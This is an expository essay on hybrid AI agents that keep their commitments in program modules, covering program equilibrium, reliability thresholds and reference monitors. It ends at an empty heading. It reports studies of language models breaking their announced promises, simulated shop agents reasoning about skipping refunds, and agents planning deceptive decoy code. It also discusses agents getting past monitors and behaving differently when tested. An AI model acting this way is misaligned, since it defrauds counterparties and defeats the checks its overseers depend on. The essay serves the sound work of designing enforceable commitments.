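# Hybrid agents whose commitments are held in program modules

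## What it means to bind an agent by a program

A hybrid agent is an AI system that combines a learned policy with a program module. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data and which nobody can read the way they read code. The module has a known meaning and contains a rule about what the agent will do. Designers combine the two mostly for strategic reasons. An agent that deals with customers, firms or other AI agents often does better if they can rely on its promises, and a rule they can read seems more reliable than a promise made in a chat. How reliable the rule is depends on how the module and the policy are connected.

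### A buyer who pays first

A buyer wants a spare part from a stranger. The part is worth 10 to her, the price is 6, and sending it costs the seller 4. The buyer has to pay first, and the seller, an AI agent, has promised to deliver if paid. If she pays and the part arrives, she gains 4 and the seller gains 2. If she pays and nothing arrives, she loses 6 and the seller keeps the whole 6. Once paid, a seller that cares only about this one sale does better by keeping the part. The buyer can work this out in advance, so she doesn't buy, and neither of them gains anything.

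The sale would go through if the seller could make a credible commitment, which is a restriction on its later choices that the buyer has reason to believe in. If the seller could make withholding impossible, it would earn 2 instead of 0, so it would profit from having fewer options. Anni Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, uses the standard example of two drivers heading for a collision, one of whom visibly throws out the steering wheel. This works only if the wheel is actually gone and the other driver sees it go. Leskelä also notes that the ability to make commitments makes threats more effective, so it isn't good for everyone in every case.

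People already use legal contracts and reputation to address this problem. *Conditional Recall*, a 2025 paper on commitment between agents, points out that contracts leave cases unspecified and are expensive to enforce, while reputation needs accurate monitoring and patient players. Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that trade across time depends on property, contract and agency law, and that AI agents still lack the identity and registration systems that let one party sue another. A restriction inside the seller is more attractive when the buyer can't easily take the seller to court.

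The restriction must be defined by a commitment rule, which is the stated condition on the agent's future actions that the other party is meant to rely on. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adopts a useful form from earlier work on agents, in which a debtor owes a creditor some action within a time window once a condition holds, unless something releases the debtor. Here, once payment has arrived, the seller owes the buyer the part within, say, two days, unless the buyer cancels.

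### What the buyer can check

In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The model could search the web for products and message people to restock the shelves. Suppose such a seller writes "I will ship as soon as you pay". What can the buyer now rely on?

A buyer can't learn much from looking inside the agent. As Hadfield and Koh describe, current agents run on language models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Developers first train these models to predict text, then adjust them in several further rounds, and often add hidden instructions. Designers can't specify in advance everything they want to reward, much as the parties to a contract can't write down every contingency, so even the designers are unsure what the finished agent is optimising. The weights are a very large file of numbers,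 with no line that deals with delivery.

The buyer can also look at past behaviour, which researchers have measured. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine language models the rules of a simple game, told each model what it had publicly announced it would do, and asked for its actual move. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for the smallest Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models had little reason to keep their promises, since the experimenters had assigned the announcements, set no penalty for breaking them, and told the models to maximise their payout. A judge model also graded the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the reasoning in the majority of cases showed little or no sign that a promise was at stake, so a buyer who read the seller's reasoning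 would often have had no warning.

In a follow-up experiment, *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed the most obvious objection by letting the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents planned privately, announced publicly and then acted, over ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game where the group's reward depends on its least diligent member, but broke 61.9% of its announcements in a game where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss. Llama-4-Maverick broke between 10.2% and 98.6%, depending on the game. Some broken announcements did no harm. For example, groups of Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish, then ordered the cheap one, and all came out ahead. But a model's good record in one kind of game told an observer little about how it would behave in another. Some models treated announcements as binding,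 while others treated them as cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs.

Shop simulations come closer to the spare-part example. Radio Royal carried a report in February 2026 of a simulated vending business in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, agreed to refund a customer for an out-of-date Snickers and then began to reason about skipping the refund. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later paid out $8.54 in refunds over six runs of a competitive version of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol came first despite refunding $655. Opus 5's reasoning during one run was that it could save money by leaving refund requests unanswered, with no obvious penalty, which is almost exactly the seller's calculation in the spare-part example. These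 were simulations with a blunt profit target, and a more careful instruction might well have changed the result, though buyers usually don't see the instruction.

Outsiders can determine from an agent's configuration alone whether a promise it makes is empty, with no theory of what its network will do. Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime could carry it out, as when a chatbot with no scheduler offers to send a reminder tomorrow. A promise that the agent could keep is "anchored" only if the agent calls the enabling tool in the same turn. When four small open-weight models had no tools and no information about their own runtime, 45.9% of their responses to follow-up requests failed, either by making an empty promise or by reporting an action that never happened. For the frontier model in the study, GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure was 4.4%. A buyer can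 use the configuration check to learn that the seller is able to ship, but not whether the seller will.

### Why a readable rule seems to help

Now suppose the seller shows the buyer this rule: if payment has arrived for an order and the buyer has not cancelled it, call the shipping tool for that order. Each of the two conditions is either true or false, so the buyer can check all four cases in a minute, without judging the seller's character or training. Game theorists have done much work on agents whose rules can be read in this way, including work on program equilibrium, in which players choose programs that can read one another. A rule in this form also makes stronger evidence possible than reading alone provides. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching to an agent's action a short mathematical proof that the action satisfies an agreed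 formal policy. The other party can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its computation.

A seller consisting only of such rules would be a poor seller, because it couldn't answer a question about whether the part fits an older machine, or find a new supplier when the old one closes. The agents that can do these things are opaque, and the gap between them and simple, readable programs is still large. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), which studies players that have partial information about each other's programs, lists the gap between its toy programs and large language models as a main piece of unfinished work. A hybrid agent is meant to work without closing this gap. The designer puts the few lines that another party needs to rely on into the program module and leaves everything else to the learned policy.

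### The two forms and the path of one order

The program module can be ordinary code around the network or compiled weights inside it. A language model only produces text, so other software has to pass it incoming messages, read its output and carry out its tool calls. In the first form, the designer writes the commitment rule into that software. In the second, the rule is written as a program, which a compiler turns into weights by a fixed procedure, without training (Tracr is the best-known such compiler). The designer then joins these weights to a trained language model, the host model. Code around the network is easier to read and change. Compiled weights are copied along with the model, and they can act on its internal computation before any output appears.

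Either way, the data take roughly the same path. Suppose the buyer emails "I've just paid for order 17" and a matching entry appears in the seller's bank feed. Grounding turns this raw input into the symbols that the rule uses, so "payment received for order 17" becomes true and "order 17 cancelled" stays false. The grounding step may be code that compares amounts and reference numbers, or a learned component that reads the email. The choice matters a good deal because the rule checks only the symbol, not the payment itself.

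If the symbols meet the rule's condition, they trigger the module, which is called invocation. The rule then yields an obligation to ship order 17 within two days. Within that obligation, the learned policy picks a carrier, writes a friendly reply and answers the question about the older machine. Finally, the agent acts, which might mean calling the shipping tool, sending an email or issuing a refund. Each path by which the agent can affect the buyer or the rest of the world is an action channel, and even a small shop has several. In some designs, the learned policy instead proposes an action first, and the rule then allows or blocks it.

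### The parts of a transformer

In the compiled form, the rule has to be implemented with the components of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back to it, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones.

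Each layer does two things. Attention moves information between positions. For the token at hand it computes a weight for every token so far, forms a weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the average to the stream; in this way the word "paid" can have an effect forty tokens later. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result. Leaving out some rescaling, if x is the stream on entry, a layer computes

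x′ = x + Attention(x)
x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and hands x″ to the next layer.

After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, giving token i, with logit zᵢ, the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The surrounding software samples one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

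Because of that last step, compiled weights that act by adding to the stream can make a forbidden token unlikely but not impossible. Suppose the only two tokens in play are "ship" and "hold", and the logit of "ship" is 3 higher. "Hold" still comes up with probability 1/(1 + e³), or about 4.7%. With a lead of 10, it comes up about once in 22,000 draws, and no finite lead brings the probability to zero. Code around the network, however, can block the action outright. Software that always takes the top-scoring token removes chance, but which token scores highest still depends on everything the host model has added to the same stream.

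### Leskelä's doubt about modules

The idea of splitting an agent into parts to make it trustworthy is older than either of these designs. Leskelä considers it in the same essay, which asks how future AI systems of comparable power might make commitments to one another. The argument for it is that a module is smaller than the whole agent, may be simpler in kind, and may have an origin that others can trace, so they can examine it largely on its own. Leskelä nevertheless questions whether modular minds are more transparent. She argues that in a complex world, the parts of an effective agent's reasoning are unlikely to separate so cleanly that no uncertainty about context remains. The agent may also find chances to defect in secret by "using seemingly trustworthy modules in underhanded ways". She makes a similar point about simple automatic devices, such as a retaliation system that sensors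 alone can set off. The intelligent agent that set up the device can still arrange the surroundings so that it gets to defect.

Suppose the seller's rule in the spare-part example is flawless, and the part ships whenever "payment received" becomes true. But the learned policy writes the invoices, and one day it directs the buyer to an account that the grounding step doesn't monitor. The money arrives, the symbol stays false, and nothing triggers the module. The buyer loses 6 despite having read the right code. This is a bypass, an action that violates the commitment rule while the program module is intact. Bypasses can also happen through the other action channels, the shared residual stream and later changes to the agent. A bypass needn't involve a scheme. Most of the broken promises that Shi and colleagues collected came without any mention of deceit, and a policy trained towards profit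 could similarly drift into giving the wrong account number.

Leskelä's doubt is a judgement, and her one example is the human brain, which is probably quite modular but whose owners are not especially transparent. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because nobody designed the brain's modules to be inspected, while a program module has one short job with a fixed meaning. She also sets a high bar, since a buyer can accept some uncertainty about context if there is a way to quantify it. But the module is easy to read because it is narrow, which leaves nearly all of the agent's competence outside it, and that is the part Leskelä worries about. She also allows that a mechanism simple enough to verify may be too simple to represent most of the contracts worth making.

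The open question for hybrid agents is when a legible rule governs what the whole agent does. We can't answer it by reading the module, because the module would look the same in the seller that ships and in the seller with the second bank account.

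## Writing the commitment as a program and setting its required reliability

### A program that cooperates with its own copy

In the spare-part sale, the buyer moves first and only the seller can cheat. If both sides have to act at the same time, both can cheat, and the sale becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with a trade of caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would rather have two caps than one. Each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, so they both keep what they have and miss a trade that both wanted.

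In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S. A common choice is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If the players meet once, the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone) is for both to defect.

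Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed what the players choose. Each player hands a program to a computer, the computer runs both programs, and each program's output is its owner's move. A program is a list of instructions, but it is also a file that other programs can read, so a player can submit this:

```
if the other program's text is the same as mine: cooperate
otherwise: defect
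```

Later authors call this program CliqueBot. If both players submit it, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits any other program, the texts differ, so CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

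Tennenholtz used the same trick to prove that, in any game with any number of players, programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they could still get if all the others tried to hold their payoff down. The shared program contains everyone's part in the agreed outcome, plus a punishment for each player whose file differs. The proof requires every program to halt, which Tennenholtz ensures by using a language without loops. It also requires the computer to run exactly the files it compared. If a player could swap files after the comparison, the players would be back in the ordinary game, where both defect.

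Exact matching is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a changed comment is enough to make the program defect against an otherwise identical one. A shop that reworded its rule without changing the meaning would lose every partner whose program still checked for the old text. Players could keep a list of approved programs, but someone would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

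### Proving what the other program will do

One repair is to look at what the other program does instead of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in formal arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

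Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, which says that if a system can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", it can prove C itself. Let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. It follows from their code that if C is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes C true. By the theorem, C is then provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. The two programs don't need identical code and can even be written in different programming languages.

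Real programs can't search forever, so Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, limit the search to proofs of at most k characters. Their program DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") tries every possible proof up to that length, and for large k two copies cooperate. When they put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the search would end without a proof and both programs would defect. CUPOD reverses the rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. By the same argument, two copies of CUPOD defect, even though its rule sounds friendlier because it gives the other side the benefit of the doubt.

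This repair requires code with an exact meaning, a proof of the relevant fact that fits the budget, and enough computing power to find that proof. Trying strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof, though Critch and colleagues expect guided search to be far faster. DUPOC defects against an opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that opponent would have cooperated.

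Short code can also mislead experts. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. In English, this rule would probably sound like a sensible precaution. They posed the program's behavior against one that always cooperates as an easy exercise, and answered that it cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* proves that, given a large enough proof-search budget, it defects against everyone. If the program defects, then "if I cooperate, you defect" is vacuously true because it doesn't cooperate. A proof that it defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The proof-checking language Lean verified this result and many others in about 159,000 lines of code, most of them written by language models.

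### Running the other program instead

The other repair is for a program to simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, the simulations never end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with randomness. Its program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the resulting move. When two copies meet, each run has a chance ε of stopping the chain, so the chain contains 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 5%. The last run cooperates and every earlier one copies it. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then repeats the other player's last move. With the payoffs above and ε at 5%, a program that always defects earns 1.2 on average against this program, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

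A program can simulate its opponent without understanding the opponent's code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, see this as the main practical advantage of simulation, because proving something about the output of, for example, a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. But the simulating program must have a copy of the opponent that it can run on inputs of its choice, and the opponent must halt. The basic method also fails with three players, because each run then starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, which is nearly two for small ε, and the number of runs quickly becomes unmanageable. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same random sequence, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go.

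*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes an early attempt to do this with real code, a 2013 tournament in which people submitted arbitrary programs that received each other's source. Analysing the source was so fragile that the top finishers ignored the source, and the organisers of the next tournament provided a ready-made, sandboxed function for simulation.

### When the program calls a learned policy

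In all these examples the text of a program settles what it does, apart from some coin flips. The text of a hybrid agent leaves part of the behaviour open, because at some lines the code asks a learned policy what to do. A simple version of the seller might look like this:

```
if paid(order) and not cancelled(order):
    carrier = policy("choose a carrier", order)
    ship(order, carrier)
else:
    send(policy("answer the customer", order))
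```

Matching still works on identical files because it doesn't depend on what the text means. The file must include the network's weights and settings, or a fingerprint computed from them. If it contains only the name of a model that a company hosts, the company can replace the model after the files match. The action that follows a match must also be ordinary code. If the matching branch leaves the decision to the policy, a match shows only that the two agents are alike, and both could cheat.

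*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small formal language for programs that converse with language models. It treats the model as an oracle, an arbitrary function that returns some text for each request. In live use, the interpreter sends requests to a real model over the network, but the theorems hold for every possible oracle. This makes them true whichever model answers, but it also means their proofs can't use anything we know about how a particular model tends to answer.

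For the seller, this means a proof can cover only what does not depend on the call to the policy. A prover can show that the code ships every order for which `paid` is true and `cancelled` is false, if the code replaces a nonsensical carrier with a standard one and stops waiting for the policy after, say, a minute. Without the time limit, a call that never returned would hold up the parcel forever, which is a practical form of the halting problem in Tennenholtz's set-up. Such a proof cannot show that the answer to the customer in the other branch is honest. And if `paid` is itself a language model reading emails, the proof shows only that the code ships every uncancelled order for which the model returns true.

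*Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes the same boundary when language models are used to check software. An argument for correctness need not depend on the model if a separate checker can validate the model's output, or if the model only makes choices that can't affect whether the conclusion is sound. The choice of carrier can meet the second condition. If the rule permits three carriers and the code accepts no others, the policy can pick badly without breaking the promise.

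In principle, the buyer can simulate the learned part by running it, but she sees only how it behaves on the inputs she tries. She also needs the seller to hand over the learned part's weights and private instructions, which many sellers would refuse to do.

### Language models that write the programs

For a long time, people studied these games with programs that theorists wrote by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let language models read and write the programs instead.

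To test reading, the researchers took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library. Each model saw the Python code of one strategy and had to predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the code to get the true answer. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88.0% of the time with comments removed and class names masked, and 84.2% of the time after a tool had replaced nearly all names with random strings. Mistral Small improved from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code when the prompt asked it to reason first. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict. The models date from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. At 88% accuracy, though, a buyer who relied on the model would misjudge about one program in eight, even on a yes-or-no question about programs averaging 76 lines.

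In an experiment on writing such programs, pairs of agents built on the open-weight model Kimi K2 played ten "meta-rounds", and the researchers repeated each pairing ten times. In every meta-round, each agent saw the opponent's code from the previous meta-round, wrote a strategy in English, and then turned it into a Python program that played ten rounds of a game. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, told others to do so cooperatively and without deceiving anyone, and allowed others to mislead the opponent.

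GPT-4o then judged how each program related to the opponent's previous one. Only agents allowed to deceive wrote "feints", programs meant mainly to mislead, with any frequency, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents. GPT-4o also saw the agents' English plans, which the opponents never saw, so the count of feints partly measures what the agents intended.

In one Coin Game program, the code differed greatly from what the agent had intended to write. The agent worked out that its opponent always followed a simple greedy rule, and planned to choose its own moves by predicting the opponent's next step. It meant to hide this with comments describing a slightly improved heuristic and a decoy function, `naive_greedy_move`, which would look like an ordinary greedy rule but never make the real decision. The delivered program contains no decoy and no comments (the prompt for the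 coding step had forbidden comments). The look-ahead is in a plain loop, under bland names such as `score_after`, where a patient reader would have found it, so the code hid less than the agent had planned. A more careful agent would presumably have kept the decoy, and the buyer's best protection is to ignore names and comments, as the masked version of the reading test forces a model to do.

The programs also inspected their opponents' code much less after the first meta-round. The agents adapted mostly by rewriting their own programs between meta-rounds in response to what had happened. Because they were free to do this, none of the programs committed its author to anything beyond the current ten rounds.

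In a smaller experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar code, without requiring an exact match. In each of ten matches, two agents wrote their programs independently and played 20 rounds. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of all moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. However, the prompt also suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on strategies like tit for tat, which would produce much the same numbers without any comparison of code. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that accepting similar code fixes CliqueBot's brittleness.

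### Turning the seller's promise into a specification

Unlike these programs, the seller's rule depends on a payment and not on what the buyer's program would do, so the buyer can read it without worrying about Löb's theorem. The designer still has to specify more than "if paid, ship". The debtor-and-creditor form that Tang and colleagues use already includes a condition, an action, a time window and a release. For a rule that runs as software inside an agent, the designer also has to specify what happens when the input is unclear and who can edit the rule.

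| Part of the specification | The seller's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The shop's account receives the full price with the order number, and the buyer has not cancelled |
| Required action | Give the listed part to a carrier, addressed to the buyer, and send her the tracking number |
| Default when the input is unclear | Return the money to the account it came from within one day |
| Duration | Ship within two days of payment; the rule covers all orders placed this year |
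| Who may change it | The shop's owner, with a week's notice, and never for an order already paid; the learned policy cannot |

The trigger should be something both parties can observe. If it is "the buyer has paid", the parties could dispute which account counts, while a bank record settles it. The required action is a compromise between what the buyer wants and what is easy to check. The buyer wants a working part on her bench, but the seller doesn't control the carrier. "Call the shipping tool" is easy to check, but shipping an empty box would satisfy it. The wording in the table falls between the two, though it doesn't specify who checks that the right part is in the box.

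The default can decide the outcome, though people tend to treat it as a detail. DUPOC and CUPOD both search for proofs about the opponent, but they differ in what they look for and what they do if they find nothing. Two copies of DUPOC playing each other reach the opposite result from two copies of CUPOD. A program also falls back on its default when a check runs out of resources. With a budget of ten characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because the obvious proof doesn't fit. With a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

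In the shop, a payment of 6 might arrive with no order number. If the default is to keep the money and wait, the buyer may lose 6, and a seller that wants to cheat only has to make its inputs unclear. If the default is to ship anyway, the seller loses 4 whenever the claim is false, and people will soon start making false claims. If the default is to return the money, both end up roughly where they began, so neither has much reason to create confusion. But returning the money doesn't help when it goes to an account that the seller's software doesn't monitor.

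Tennenholtz's computer guarantees that the file the other player reads is the file that runs. A shop can update its software between the moment the buyer reads the rule and the moment her payment arrives, much as the agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment rewrote their programs between meta-rounds. The shop's commitment therefore needs terms that set its duration and the right to change it. If the owner can change a rule at any time, the rule only states current policy. Exempting orders already paid from changes makes it a commitment, and the notice period lets a buyer who is about to pay find out that the terms are changing.

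### How often the rule may fail

No hybrid agent will follow its specification every single time, so the buyer has to decide how much failure she can accept. Let ℓ be the leak rate, the probability that the agent breaks the rule in a situation where the rule applies. From here on, R is her payoff if the seller serves her, P her payoff if she stays out, and S her payoff if she pays and the seller cheats her. If she trusts the seller, she expects

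(1 − ℓ)R + ℓS = R − ℓ(R − S).

Trusting is at least as good as staying out when this is no smaller than P, which gives

ℓ ≤ (R − P) / (R − S).

The numerator is how much better off she is with a deal that goes well than with no deal. The denominator is how much better off she is with a deal that goes well than with one that goes badly.

In the spare-part example, R is 4, P is 0 and S is −6, so she should buy if the leak rate is at most 4/10. This standard is surprisingly lax because the bargain is so good for her. With R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, she could accept a leak rate of two in three. If her factory stops when the part doesn't come, so that R = 3, P = 1 and S = −20, her limit is 2/23, or about 8.7%. If S is −200, the limit is just under 1%.

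The formula assumes that she cares only about the average result. A buyer who couldn't survive the loss should set a stricter limit, which we can represent by making S more negative. The formula also assumes that she has some estimate of ℓ, and the lower the limit, the more tests it takes to show that an agent meets it. The limit applies to the whole agent. If the rule's code is perfect but the grounding step misses one payment in ten, and nothing else catches those orders, the leak rate is at least 10% and the factory owner should stay out.

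Critch and colleagues build a similar threshold into a program. A probabilistic version of DUPOC searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large search budgets and q of at least one half, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. The factory owner's limit corresponds to q = 21/23, or about 91%. If both sides of a deal had to perform and each were only that reliable, the guaranteed minimum probability that both would perform would fall to 19/23, or about 83%.

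Stricter standards also require better information. In the simulations of *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, programs had only partial information about their opponents, and each cooperated only if it assigned enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with. The simulations used eight toy programs, and those that earned more became more common. When the required probability was 50%, full cooperation became possible once signals about behaviour removed 14% of the uncertainty about who the opponent was. At 80%, the signals had to remove 48% of the uncertainty, and at 100%, they had to remove all of it. The figures depend on the choice of programs, but a buyer with a limit of 8.7% is at the demanding end of this range.

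### Why the average leak rate misleads

A seller might advertise that it breaks its promise in only 0.6% of orders, which is low enough even for the buyer who stands to lose 200. Suppose it handles 990 small orders at 6 each and ten large ones at 6,000 each, and fails on one small order in a thousand and half of the large ones. The expected number of failures is 0.99 + 5, or about six in a thousand orders, so the advertisement is accurate. But the failed orders account for more than 45% of the money buyers pay, and a buyer placing a large order faces a leak rate of 50%.

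A larger order lowers the limit only if the possible loss grows faster than the gain, as it does for the factory owner. If every payoff is a thousand times larger, the ratio stays the same, and the limit in the spare-part example is still 40%. Large orders differ mainly because the leak rate itself may change. The seller gains more by keeping the money, and a policy that has learned to pursue profit may respond to that. Shi and colleagues' results make this plausible, since the same model kept every announcement in one game and broke most of them in another. In ordinary code, the buyer could read a line that made an exception for orders above 5,000, but a network has no such line.

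Partial testing leaves the same gap. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a player has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. If both players have them, the stable outcomes in pure strategies are exactly those of the ordinary game without readable programs, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that both defect. Black-box testing is one of the paper's examples. If the buyer has seen the agent's behaviour only on certain inputs, the agent can do anything on the others, and testing deters cheating only when the agent can't tell real inputs from test inputs. The agent can easily tell an order for 6,000 from a test order for 6, so the factory owner should compare her 8.7% with the leak rate on orders like hers, measured in tests that the agent can't tell from real orders.

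## Keeping the rule in ordinary code around the learned policy

### A gate in front of the tools

The shop's owner can lower its leak rate without retraining anything by putting the commitment rule into the software that carries out the policy's tool calls. In the simplest design, the policy proposes an action, and the code runs, changes or blocks it. In the earlier sketch of the seller, the code controlled the process and called the policy for details. Having the policy propose the actions instead suits a shop where most of the work is open-ended.

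```
for each action the policy proposes:
    if it would give away a part reserved for a paid order:
        block it and tell the policy why
    else if it ships a paid order by an unapproved carrier:
        switch to the standard carrier and run it
    else:
        run it
```

Suppose the buyer has paid for order 17 and the shop has one part left. Another customer offers 9 for it, and the policy proposes shipping it to him. The code looks up the part in a stock list that the policy can't edit, finds the reservation and blocks the shipment. The policy's reasoning isn't an input to this check, so even an excellent argument for the other sale wouldn't change the result.

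### The reference monitor

The theory of such gates is much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the US Air Force's wish to let people with different security clearances share one computer. The main worry was a malicious user who already had a legitimate account and could run programs, so keeping outsiders out would not help. A learned policy with access to the shop's tools is in much the same position as that user. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do.

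Anderson required the monitor to run on every attempt, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed all three requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of that system ran in a mode that suspended the memory check. GCOS III as a whole could not serve as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

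In the shop, the first condition fails if the gate covers the shipping tool but the policy can also redirect a parcel on the carrier's website. The second fails if the policy can write to the folder that holds the gate or the stock list. Ten lines of code seem to meet the third easily, but the database underneath them counts toward the size too. Size matters because, as Anderson pointed out, a team of testers that fails to break in hasn't shown that a system is secure.

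### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

A gate that meets all three conditions still doesn't ensure that the seller keeps its promise. If the policy answers other customers and orders more stock but never proposes an action for order 17, the gate has nothing to block and the buyer loses her 6.

This is a general limit, which Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out for monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far and no information about later ones. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation happens at a definite point and can't be repaired afterwards. Let σ be a run of the program and σ[..i] its first i steps. A rule is a safety property if, for every σ that breaks it,

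there is an i such that σ[..i] followed by τ breaks the rule, whatever the continuation τ.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The program breaks the rule at the moment it sends a message, and the monitor needs to remember only whether the program has read a file. With "eventually deliver the part", there is no such moment for the monitor to step in, because the seller could still deliver tomorrow however long it has waited. This is a liveness property, meaning a requirement that any finite run could still go on to meet.

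Schneider also discusses a customer who has paid a service provider, a case very close to the spare-part sale. A monitor can prevent the provider from doing anything except serving that customer. But the provider can satisfy this rule by doing nothing, and halting an idle program doesn't help the customer.

Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem. "Ship within two days" is a safety property, because nothing the seller does on the third day can undo the delay. But the monitor can only halt the seller, and the two days would still run out. Schneider notes that the monitor could enforce a limit counted in execution steps instead of seconds, since a halted program takes no more steps. That wouldn't help the buyer, because a seller halted forever would stay within the limit without ever shipping.

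### Code that can hold back payments and ship parcels

Code that keeps a promise to act must therefore be able to do more than stop the program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) analysed monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. Such a monitor can hold back a series of steps while the program continues as if they had been accepted, then release them together once they form a complete and permitted transaction. With these powers it can enforce every safety property worth enforcing and some liveness properties, such as a rule that any program that does something must eventually perform an audit.

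The shop can use the same idea if the buyer pays by card. The code places a hold on her card and collects the money only once the carrier has the parcel, so she isn't charged if the policy never ships. The owner has then replaced "deliver after payment", which a gate can't enforce, with "never collect before shipping", which it can.

This works only for steps that the code can postpone. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email that can't wait because the program needs the reply before it can go on. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves that a gate that must decide before each of an AI agent's irreversible tool calls can enforce only safety properties. For example, it can't enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. The gate can't take back a payment if no confirmation comes, and blocking the payment would also block agents that would have confirmed.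 Ray also proves that letting the gate replace one action with another doesn't enlarge the class of rules it can enforce.

If the buyer pays by bank transfer, the money has already arrived and there is nothing left to hold back. The code then has to do the shipping itself when the policy doesn't:

```
every hour, for each paid order not yet shipped or cancelled:
    if 36 hours have passed since payment:
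        if the part is in stock: ship it by the standard carrier
        else: return the money
```

This loop runs whether or not the policy proposes anything, so it handles the silent seller. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't insert an action that requires a secret key it lacks, so the loop must have its own logins at the carrier and the bank. The part or the money must also still be there after 36 hours. The first gate protects the part, and the owner should add a line that stops the policy from spending money it may have to return. The refund breaks the promise to ship, but it leaves the buyer at 0 instead of −6.

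### Shields that plan ahead

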